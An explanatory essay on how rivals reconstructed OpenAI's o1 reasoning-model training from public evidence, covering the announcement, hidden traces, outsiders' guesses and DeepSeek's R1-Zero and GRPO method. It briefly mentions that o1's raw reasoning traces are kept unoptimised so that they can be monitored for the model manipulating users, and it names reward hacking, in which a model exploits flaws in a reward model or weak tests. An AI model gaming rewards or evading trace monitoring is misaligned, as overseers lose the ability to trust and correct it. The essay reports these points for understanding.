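# Rebuilding frontier AI methods from public evidence that they work

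## What did OpenAI reveal about o1, and what did it hide?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out long step-by-step working before it answers. OpenAI published o1's high test scores but not the method behind them, and it hid nearly all of the working from users. Within about four months, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had models with comparable results. DeepSeek's model, R1, showed users its working. After R1's release, OpenAI began to show more of the reasoning of a later model, o3-mini (Jackson, *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, 2025).

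According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models with this technique. The o1 case still matters because it is unusually well documented, and because companies and governments that want to keep a capability from spreading need to know how much they reveal by showing that it exists.

### Some terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model can continue a document, but it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or reason through problems.

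Reinforcement learning is one way to train a model further. The model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can calculate the reward by comparing the answer with a known result or by running tests on the code. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Alternatively, a developer can build a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer.

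A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Traces were familiar well before o1. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison described the new models as an extension of a trick from a 2022 paper, in which the user adds "think step by step" to a question. Writing a longer trace uses more test-time compute, which is the computation spent on answering a question rather than on training the model.

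Distillation means training one model on the text that another model returns to its users. If that text includes reasoning traces, a rival can train its own model to imitate them without first working out how to produce them.

### The announcement of 12 September 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post that introduced o1, contains very little about method. Its main claim is that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" teaches the model to think productively using its chain of thought. OpenAI called this process highly data-efficient and wrote that the model learns through it to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one fails.

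*o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, concluded from OpenAI's announcement that o1 was still a conventional language model. OpenAI had started from a pretrained model and changed what came afterwards, so the innovation was in the data and the training process, not the architecture. A rival with a good base model could infer that it did not need to start again.

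OpenAI supported the statement with two scatter plots. Both have accuracy on AIME on the vertical axis, AIME being a 15-problem contest for the strongest American high-school students, and both count a problem as solved only if the model gets it in a single attempt. The horizontal axis is compute on a logarithmic scale: training compute in one plot, test-time compute in the other. Accuracy climbs smoothly in each. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes the test-time plot as a constant rate of improvement with the logarithm of compute, which one can write as

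accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute).

On this reading, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b percentage points. This can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI gave no figures for compute, so a rival could not tell how much was used for any point on the curves. The rival could still use the curves for planning, because if gains arrive smoothly, a modest gain in a small experiment is a reason to run a larger one.

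The post also included a table of scores, with GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general-purpose model, for comparison.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science), single attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

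The last column describes a model that the public could not yet use. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version, and a smaller model called o1-mini. The full o1 followed in December. For three months, outsiders could check the claim for a model that solved under half of the AIME problems in one attempt, but had to trust OpenAI on the rest. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) reported a larger jump, from 13% for GPT-4o to 83% for the new model. Those figures match the majority-vote row.

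Some of the results are more informative about test-time compute than the curves. o1 reached 93% accuracy on the AIME when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem. OpenAI also tested a version with extra programming training under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, while random submissions would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI thus disclosed that it had a model that could score solutions, but it did not say whether that model had played any part in training o1.

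Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some ordinary writing tasks. A commenter on the primer guessed that much of the reward was verifiable, and noted that this pattern would fit that guess.

### The printed traces

OpenAI also printed eight complete reasoning traces from o1-preview. One of them solves a cipher. The prompt gives a line of scrambled letters with its meaning, "Think step by step", and asks the model to decode a second line the same way. GPT-4o's answer, printed alongside, breaks off with a request for more rules. The o1-preview trace, also in OpenAI's *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), the Swedish edition of the post, starts with letter counts, which show that each coded word is twice as long as the plain one. The model then tries and drops every second letter, anagrams, sums and subtraction before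 averaging the alphabet positions of a pair of letters. O is 15 and y is 25, so the average is 20, and the twentieth letter is T. The rule works on the remaining pairs. Near the end, the model counts 22 letters in the last coded word and gets stuck on a leftover z, until it numbers the letters one by one and gets 20. The decoded message is "There are three R's in strawberry".

In *What does O1's Thought Look Like?*, the outside research group GAIR-NLP counted the words in all eight traces. The cipher trace has 8,915 tokens and contains "Alternatively" 21 times and "Wait" 13 times. The traces range from 510 tokens, for a safety question, to 18,751, for a mathematics problem, and total about 41,000. The group found that harder problems had longer traces, and it interpreted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of self-correction.

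Rivals had to decide how far to trust what OpenAI revealed. One commenter on the primer warned against reading much into isolated sentences of the announcement, because its purpose was marketing. The statement that o1 "learns to correct its mistakes", for example, might be true in a sense that fits every language model. Another commenter replied by quoting the traces, and I think that mostly answers the objection.

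OpenAI chose the examples, so they can't be used to judge how often o1 reasons well. But they show that o1 can do what the announcement described, writing out and dropping half a dozen wrong ideas before it reaches the right one. Rivals could also see from the traces what form to aim for, which was continuous, ordinary English with the errors left in.

OpenAI's researchers added a little in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman recalled the training run that had convinced him. The model beat all of the team's purpose-built mathematics systems, and in its traces he saw it get stuck, write "Wait, this is wrong" and go back. He had not expected that from a program that only predicts the next token. The primer quotes Brown as saying that the team had been discussing how to enable such behaviour, and the model was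 learning it without their help. This is useful to a rival because it suggests that backtracking does not have to be programmed in. Brown also told Sequoia that o1 had taken years of research, much of which had failed, but outsiders heard no details of the failures.

### What OpenAI withheld

Reinforcement learning is a large family of methods, and OpenAI did not say which one it used. Jerry Tworek, the company's research lead, mentioned "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a new dataset made for o1 but described neither, in a remark to The Verge that Digital Trends' *OpenAI Project Strawberry model has arrived* repeats. The safety document for the o1 models, called the system card (OpenAI, 2024), lists the data only by broad category: public web data, scientific literature, paywalled archives from partners, and datasets made in-house. Its section on training does not specify the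 algorithm, reward or amount of compute.

These omissions were deliberate and substantial. On release day, OpenAI researcher Jason Wei said "Obviously I cannot spill the secret" before expressing amazement that a small model could pass 60% on AIME. Willison quoted the remark in *o1-mini is the most surprising research result I've seen*. The primer sets aside questions such as which learning algorithm to use and whether the model should learn from its own latest attempts or from older ones, but concedes that they are the hard part. A team could know everything in the announcement and still spend months on training runs that fail.

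OpenAI published eight of o1's reasoning traces but would not show users the raw traces for their own questions. The main reason it gave was monitoring. If a trace is legible and faithful to what the model is computing, developers can read it for signs that, for example, the model is trying to manipulate the user. This only works if OpenAI doesn't train the traces to look acceptable, and it did not want to show customers traces without that training. OpenAI said it also considered user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

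Willison read "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other developers from training on the traces, and it is hard to see what else it could mean. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor, because a developer can take a session that eventually reaches the right answer, cut out the dead ends and train on the clean version. If traces are worth that much to OpenAI, they have some value to a competitor too. The monitoring argument is coherent, but it does not explain why the company mentioned competition. OpenAI also warned people who pressed o1 about its reasoning that they could lose access, according to an Ars Technica report that Landymore relays in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* ("Strawberry" was the project's code name).

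### What users could still see

OpenAI still showed ChatGPT users a model-written summary of the trace, and it had trained o1 to carry any useful ideas from the trace into the answer. Developers using OpenAI's API received no summary, but they received a count of the hidden tokens because they paid for them. Willison noted that OpenAI advised setting aside around 25,000 tokens for reasoning, and that a reply could take from a few seconds to several minutes.

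OpenAI also published prices. Its *o1 Preview* page lists $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. VentureBeat's *What OpenAI's new o1-preview and o1-mini models mean for developers* puts GPT-4o at $5 and $15 at the time. At o1-preview's output price, a full 25,000-token reasoning budget cost $1.50 per question. OpenAI at first limited ChatGPT subscribers to 30 o1-preview messages a week, later 50, and opened the API only to its heavier customers, at 20 requests a minute. That rate allows 28,800 requests a day, so those customers could still collect answers in bulk.

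Token counts alone revealed something about how o1 worked through a problem, though nothing about how OpenAI had trained it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used them to study o1-preview without seeing its reasoning. In one task, the model had to form acronyms from either the first letters of a list of words, which is common, or the second letters, which is rare. Accuracy was 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, so accuracy did not show a meaningful difference in difficulty, but the rare version took far more hidden tokens.

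### Four kinds of leak

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, classifies the ways true information can do harm. It distinguishes detailed data, such as a weapon blueprint, from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that sometimes "the mere demonstration" that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it, and that a rival who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having. For o1, it helps to divide the information slightly differently, by what a competitor could do with it.

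| What leaks | Where it came from in o1's case | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it works | Test scores, public use of o1-preview | Justify spending money and staff on the problem |
| Which direction works | The sentence on reinforcement learning, the two curves, remarks in interviews | Drop other approaches |
| How the system behaves | Token counts, delays, summaries, the style of the printed traces | Check whether its own model is developing in a similar way |
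| Outputs that others can train on | Answers, summaries, the eight printed traces | Distil |

An existence proof is public evidence that a capability can be achieved, without the method. A direction hint is public information about which kind of method works, short of a usable recipe. OpenAI supplied both on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate. The eight printed traces belong in two rows of the table because a rival could study them or train on them, though eight is very few for training. OpenAI restricted the supply of outputs by hiding the rest, but this did not weaken the existence proof or the direction hint.

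Independent replication here means rebuilding a method without its code, weights or written recipe, and without training on its outputs. A team that has read OpenAI's announcement can still qualify, even though the announcement gave it a hint about which direction to pursue.

Strict cases are hard to find. People post chatbot answers all over the web, and developers collect web text to train base models, so a company can end up training on a competitor's outputs without meaning to. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check. Researchers also change employers and talk to each other, and the knowledge they pass on leaves no public record. Timing doesn't help much either. The lag, meaning the time between the first public demonstration of a capability and a rival's comparable result, was about four months for o1. That is consistent with a quick rebuild, a project already under way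 before September, or copying.

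## What did outsiders infer from o1, and where did they guess wrong?

OpenAI had said that reinforcement learning produced o1's reasoning, but outsiders had to work out what the training rewarded and whether o1 ran some kind of search while it answered. Between September and December 2024, researchers proposed answers in talks, essays and code. Many researchers expected a more complicated method than the one DeepSeek later showed to be enough.

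### Four hypotheses

*Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a late-2024 talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, drew on published research, conversations with experts and social media rumours. Rush and Ritter started from OpenAI's one sentence about its method. "Reinforcement learning" suggested to them that the reward came from problems with checkable answers. "Using its chain of thought" suggested that the extra test-time compute went into a single stream of text, and "data-efficient" suggested a limited set of problems. They also assumed that o1 was one language model and that it had learned its habits without expert examples to copy. They thought four training methods were worth considering.

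The simplest hypothesis is guess and check. The developer samples many traces for each problem, runs a checker on the final answers, trains the model on the traces that succeeded, and repeats. Outsiders inferred this from the apparent use of checkable problems. Rush and Ritter liked its simplicity and good results in earlier work. But they had seen no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself, and it searches inefficiently, because the model has to find a whole correct solution by chance before it can learn anything.

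Process rewards give the model feedback along the way. To find out how promising a half-finished trace is, the developer can let the model finish it several times and count the successes:

value of a partial trace ≈ correct finishes ÷ all finishes sampled.

This takes a lot of compute, so the developer usually trains a process reward model to predict the value. OpenAI researchers, including Lightman of the o1 team, had published work on such models in 2023. In a printed trace from an English exercise, o1-preview considers an answer and writes "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." That could be the output of a scoring model, although OpenAI would then have had to merge the writer and the scorer into one model.

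The third candidate was explicit tree search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Here the model proposes several possible next steps, explores some of the branches and learns from the results. In Monte Carlo tree search, the usual algorithm, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

w/N + α · √(ln N_parent / N),

where N is the number of visits to the branch, w is the number of those visits that ended in success, and N_parent is the number of visits to the step before. The first term favours branches that have worked and the second favours branches that the program has hardly tried, with α setting the balance. One clue was OpenAI's test-time compute plot, since a bigger search is an obvious way to spend more compute. Another was Noam Brown, who had built poker programs around search and had said publicly that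 he wished he had known earlier how much scaling it up would help. Against this hypothesis, Rush and Ritter listed the cost of keeping many branches open, the complexity of the algorithm, and comments from OpenAI.

Finally, OpenAI might have taught o1 to correct itself within one long trace. The developer takes a failed attempt, finds a correction that works, and trains on the whole text with the mistake left in. In a variant, the developer runs a tree search and writes it out, dead ends included, as continuous text for the model to imitate. Outsiders suspected this kind of training because the printed traces contained so much backtracking. Rush and Ritter warned that the model might learn to ignore the mistakes, or might encounter different ones in practice. Brown also remarked that o1 was working out such behaviour without the team's help, which fits badly with built-in corrections.

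### A bet and its reversal

Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, made a detailed guess that o1 used search, and later withdrew it. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a September essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he started from o1-preview's price, which was four times GPT-4o's for output tokens. Lambert thought o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, so he looked for hidden computation that would explain the difference. He guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step and rated them before continuing.

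The compute plot seemed to Lambert to support this, because OpenAI could have produced it by varying the number of candidates. The traces also seemed to support it, because ordinary language models tended to stick with an error once they had made it, and he doubted that a model could recover without some way of grading its own steps. An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert thought this description might be incomplete.

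On 4 December, Lambert argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He pointed out that OpenAI could have made the plot without any search by having the model answer each problem many times, sorting the answers by how many tokens they used, and calculating the accuracy of each group. In his new account, o1 writes one long trace, and its reward in training comes mostly from checkable final answers. He still expected OpenAI to use other language models to find the error in some failed traces and suggest a better next step.

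Lambert also had some evidence from his own laboratory, where his team had trained Tülu 3, an open model, on outcome rewards for longer than was useful. The model had started to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one trace. This is an anecdote about one model, but it is more direct evidence than a price list. One reader replied that they had originally believed OpenAI, since the company called o1 a model and each printed trace was a single continuous text, but that Lambert's early essays had then convinced them that search was quite possible.

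### Building traces from trees

GAIR-NLP, the group that counted the words in OpenAI's printed traces, used its findings to make training data. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) describes the group's work from 12 September to 8 October, much of it at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers did not expect to match o1 and mainly wanted to document their attempt. Two doctoral students in mathematics helped them map the reasoning in one of the traces. They thought it resembled a walk through a tree, in which the model follows a branch, detects a mistake and turns back.

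"O1 Replication Journey" proposed training a model on the whole search for a solution, including wrong turns, and called this "journey learning". It called training on the correct path alone "shortcut learning". To produce the training examples, the team first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek to write solutions in numbered steps. They then sampled several possible next steps at each point, which produced a tree of partial solutions. With three options per step and ten steps, the last level of the tree would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries, so they had to discard most branches early. An open process reward model did not judge steps in hard problems well, so the team replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini.

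A program then walked through each tree, made a limited number of detours into wrong branches, and joined the steps with explanations of the errors. Models trained on this raw text did poorly, so the group had GPT-4o rewrite it to read smoothly, and ended up with 327 examples. For comparison, the group trained the same models on 327 shortcuts from the same trees. The table gives accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset for two versions of the DeepSeek model that had first been trained on different solution data.

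| Training | Version 1 (Abel data) | Version 2 (PRM800K data) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 327 examples | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| With shortcuts | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| With journeys | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| With further training on pairs of right and wrong answers | 47.2% | 44.0% |

Journeys outscored shortcuts by 8.4 and 8.0 percentage points, or 42 and 40 problems. In one of the group's sample solutions, the model makes an arithmetic mistake and gets a = −3.5. It checks this value against the last coefficient of a polynomial and finds that 6 would have to equal 7. It then writes "Wait a second" and arrives at the correct value, −3.

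This is decent evidence that a few hundred examples can train a small model to backtrack. The gain may also come partly from the amount of training text, since journey examples are longer than shortcut examples. Some of it may be distillation, because o1-mini judged the steps and GPT-4o rewrote the results. The group openly used distillation in its second report. By the definition in the previous section, this was not an independent replication.

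Qin and colleagues called journey learning the most crucial part of o1 that they had decoded, but said they lacked the evidence to verify their ideas about how o1's long thoughts work. Their experiment can't verify those ideas, because a model can learn to imitate backtracking from examples even if o1 acquired it in some other way.

### Bets on search and dense rewards

In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, published a roadmap for reproducing o1. The researchers, from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, divided the work into four parts:

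- Policy initialization prepares a model to reason, through pretraining, fine-tuning and prompts. The group took six behaviours to aim for from OpenAI's printed traces, such as breaking a task down and proposing alternatives.
- Reward design decides what feedback the model gets.
- Search finds better solutions than plain sampling would.
- Learning updates the model on the solutions that search has found.

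The group thought that OpenAI had probably used a process reward model for mathematics and code, because a correct final answer can come from faulty steps and because process rewards are dense, meaning they are given throughout a trace and not only at its end. The group also believed that search was crucial to both training and running o1, because there are so many possible long answers that sampling them one by one seemed inefficient.

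There is some theory in favour of dense rewards. A developer can replace the reward r for a step with

r + γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Here φ estimates how promising a partial solution is and γ sets how much later rewards count. In principle, then, the developer can give the model more frequent guidance towards the same goal. The difficulty is that φ usually describes one particular version of the model, and training keeps changing the model. Zeng and colleagues cited an experiment in which estimates made for a different model did harm. They also listed outdated reward models and the definition of a "step" among the unsolved problems, so they knew about the risks and still thought this the likelier route.

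In *O1-CODER*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) at Beijing Jiaotong University planned a six-step method for programming, based on a similar guess about o1. They would train a model to write test cases, use Monte Carlo tree search to produce worked solutions, fine-tune the main model on those solutions, and train a process reward model on the same data. Reinforcement learning would then combine the step scores with the test results, and the improved model would generate new data for another round.

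The report had results only for some of the components, and Zhang and colleagues left results for the full loop to a later version. Known-correct programs passed 80.8% of the generated tests at first and 89.2% after further training. Planning in pseudocode generally made the models less likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the code was better when the plan was sound. The report also listed 15 other efforts to reproduce o1, including early releases from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which suggests how quickly others in the field had started working on it.

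### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), provided the best test of these guesses. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without step scores or a search tree, rewarding it only for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with the 74.4% OpenAI had announced for o1. During training, R1-Zero also began to check its work and try alternatives.

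DeepSeek's algorithm is close to guess and check, except that it also learns from failed attempts. It removes the main objection to rewarding outcomes alone, that nobody had shown a model could learn to correct itself this way.

DeepSeek had also tried the more elaborate methods. It gave three reasons why process reward models had disappointed:

1. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
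2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
3. The model being trained learns to exploit the flaws of the reward model, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. It prompted its model to mark separate reasoning steps, and a second model, the value model, estimated which partial solutions were promising. DeepSeek repeatedly trained both models on the solutions that the search found. But text offers exponentially more possible continuations than chess offers moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, which could leave the model stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train, and its errors affected everything that followed because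 it guided the search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had depended on a value model that kept improving, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that for text.

DeepSeek wrote that these failures did not show that the methods could not work. That caution is warranted because the account includes no scores or compute figures, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the attempts were or how narrowly they failed. DeepSeek also found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, and said tree search could still help a trained model at test time.

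Some of the problems may be specific to DeepSeek's set-up. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PRIME, a method that addresses the problem of outdated reward models by updating its process reward model during training, and combines the step scores with outcome rewards. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into training with verifiable rewards, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning training, which is a different combination from the one DeepSeek tested.

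The objection about compute has held up better, at least for small models. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared outcome rewards with step rewards, which they estimated by completing each partial solution several times. After the same number of training updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with step rewards was 1.5 percentage points ahead of one with only outcome rewards. But the extra completions took 91% of the tokens it generated. When both models were given the same number of tokens, the step-reward model completed 50 updates to the other's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. Versions that used less compute lost by less, but none of the four kinds of dense reward tested beat outcome rewards once compute was taken into account.

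These models wrote answers of a few hundred tokens, whereas DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero tens of thousands. Step rewards might help more in long traces, where it is harder to tell which part contributed to the final score. *ConsensusBench* (2026) describes that problem as essentially unsolved, even though outcome-based methods have become the dominant way to train reasoning.

### How much the clues helped

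OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so outsiders can't be certain that a guess about o1 itself was wrong. Process rewards may have played some part in its training. But R1-Zero refutes the belief that a rival needed process rewards or tree search to get comparable results.

The public clues narrowed the possibilities a great deal. Outsiders widely agreed that the method involved reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and many identified checkable answers as the likely source of reward. Rush and Ritter's short list included a method closely related to the one that worked.

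OpenAI's plainest statements were the best guide. A rival who believed that o1 was one model, that it learned through reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought, and that backtracking emerged without being designed would have been heading in the right direction. The indirect clues were more misleading. The high price could have reflected scarcity rather than hidden search, and the compute plot had at least two explanations. The traces looked like records of a tree search, which misled several groups into thinking they needed tree search to produce them.

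Lambert's word "psyop" implies that OpenAI encouraged this on purpose. The evidence for that is weak, because OpenAI staff had said o1 was a model, not a system.

The wrong guesses probably hurt small groups more than large ones. DeepSeek could try process rewards and tree search, give up on both and still succeed with outcome rewards. It also reported that its first reinforcement learning runs, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and that it saw clear improvement only with models of 32 billion or more. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve in a separate experiment, so small models could sometimes benefit. Even so, a university team could have guessed the right method, tested it on the general-purpose model it could afford, and concluded that it didn't work.

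## How did DeepSeek and Moonshot train reasoning models?

In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published training methods for models comparable to o1. The methods used different update rules but were otherwise mostly similar. Both companies let a large model write at length, checked its final answers, and made the reasoning traces that led to correct answers more likely. Neither company used a search tree or scored individual reasoning steps.

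### The releases

| Date | Release | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, with scores for the full o1 | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 5 December 2024 | Full o1 | 84 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

*deepseek R1 Kimi k1.5* (2025), a blog post dated 20 January, summarises both January papers. The lag behind the full o1 is 130 days counting from when OpenAI published the model's scores, or 46 days counting from when the public could use it.

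The lag behind o1-preview was shorter, at least in mathematics. On its website, DeepSeek (2024) said R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, and it let users see the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also published its own version of OpenAI's test-time plot, which showed AIME accuracy rising as the reasoning traces got longer. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, accuracy was 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% with more than 100,000. o1-preview had scored 44.6% in a single attempt, but OpenAI had not disclosed how many tokens that took, so nobody could compare the two models at equal compute.

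*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a release-day post on the forum LessWrong, described the new model as weaker than o1-preview outside mathematics and coding. The writer was still surprised, having thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

R1-Lite-Preview was built on a smaller base model than DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. R1 used a different, larger base model. R1-Lite-Preview shows that DeepSeek had some version of the method working within ten weeks of o1-preview's release. Moving to the larger model probably caused part of the further delay until R1's release in January.

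### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as an experiment, applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and R1 as the product. It described both in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and published a revised version in Nature that September with more detail on data, settings and cost.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It put each question in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. The template did not advise the model to check its work or try alternatives, because DeepSeek wanted to see whether these habits would appear without such advice.

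Training then repeated a simple loop:

1. Take a question with a checkable answer.
2. Have the model write 16 separate answers, each with its own trace.
3. Give each answer a verifiable reward for accuracy and a format reward for using the tags properly.
4. Adjust the model so that the better answers in the group become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Each update used 32 questions, which makes 512 answers. Over 10,400 updates, the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts.

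DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It excluded mathematical proofs because a program could not reliably mark them. The official tests for many of the contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek threw out any test that a known-correct solution failed and kept those that caught known-wrong solutions, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing bad solutions if they pass the tests.

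### The update rule

For the fourth step, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced it in February 2024, seven months before o1. GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) · Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · Dᵢ ) ]

where

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

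Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) − log( π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) ) − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is a question, and E is the average over questions and the answers sampled for them.
- G is the number of answers in a group, oᵢ is the i-th answer including its trace, and rᵢ is its reward. The sum Σᵢ runs over the group.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer oᵢ.
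- π_old is the version of the model that wrote the answers, so ρᵢ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then.
- Aᵢ, the advantage, compares an answer's reward with the rest of its group. "Mean" is the group's average reward and "std" its standard deviation.
- The clip function holds ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses.
- Dᵢ estimates how far the model has moved from a reference version, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it.

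Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. (If all four use the tags properly, the format reward raises every score equally and cancels out.) The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the first answer, including any false starts before the solution, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three.

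The clip keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. If ε were 0.2, the objective would stop rewarding increases in the correct answer's probability beyond 20%. The clip is necessary because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model was no longer the same one that had written the answers. The penalty β · Dᵢ limits change over a longer period. DeepSeek replaced the reference version with the current model every 400 updates, which let the model gradually move far from where it started.

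When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, there are no differences to learn from. This may help explain why DeepSeek's early runs on small models brought no gains on AIME. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 72% of groups. When just one of the 16 answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.87, which is more than each correct answer gets in a group with more successes.

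GRPO was attractive because it saved compute. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model called a critic, typically as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline. DeepSeek argued that a critic is particularly unreliable for long traces because the model may later contradict what it has written so far. In the February 2024 paper, Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school-level problems, which was modest compared with later gains.

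A rival did not need GRPO to train a reasoning model. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on MATH, PPO did much worse at a common default setting but came close after DeepSeek tuned it. A team that knew only PPO could have reached similar results with more compute and time.

### What changed during training

R1-Zero's final score on AIME 2024 is 77.9% in the Nature version of the paper and 71.0% in the preprint, which also reports 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The higher single-attempt score probably reflects the last stretch of training. At about update 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

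The traces had been growing before that, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any reward for length. Correct answers were more common among the longer attempts, so training led the model to write more. Accuracy rose most on hard problems, from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of MATH's five levels. The three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

DeepSeek also asked three people to choose words that indicate reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and counted them in the traces. Their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after 8,000. DeepSeek presented this as evidence that different kinds of reflection emerge at different stages. But the increase in "wait" after update 8,000 came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit,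 so the higher limit may explain part of the increase.

The preprint's best-known example comes from a problem with nested square roots. An intermediate version of R1-Zero stops partway through the algebra, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the original equation. DeepSeek called it an aha moment for the researchers too. One trace can't show how often restarts helped, but the word counts show that they became more common as accuracy rose.

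R1-Zero was of little use as an assistant. Its traces mixed languages and were hard to read, and its final summaries often contained only the answer. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base.

### From R1-Zero to R1

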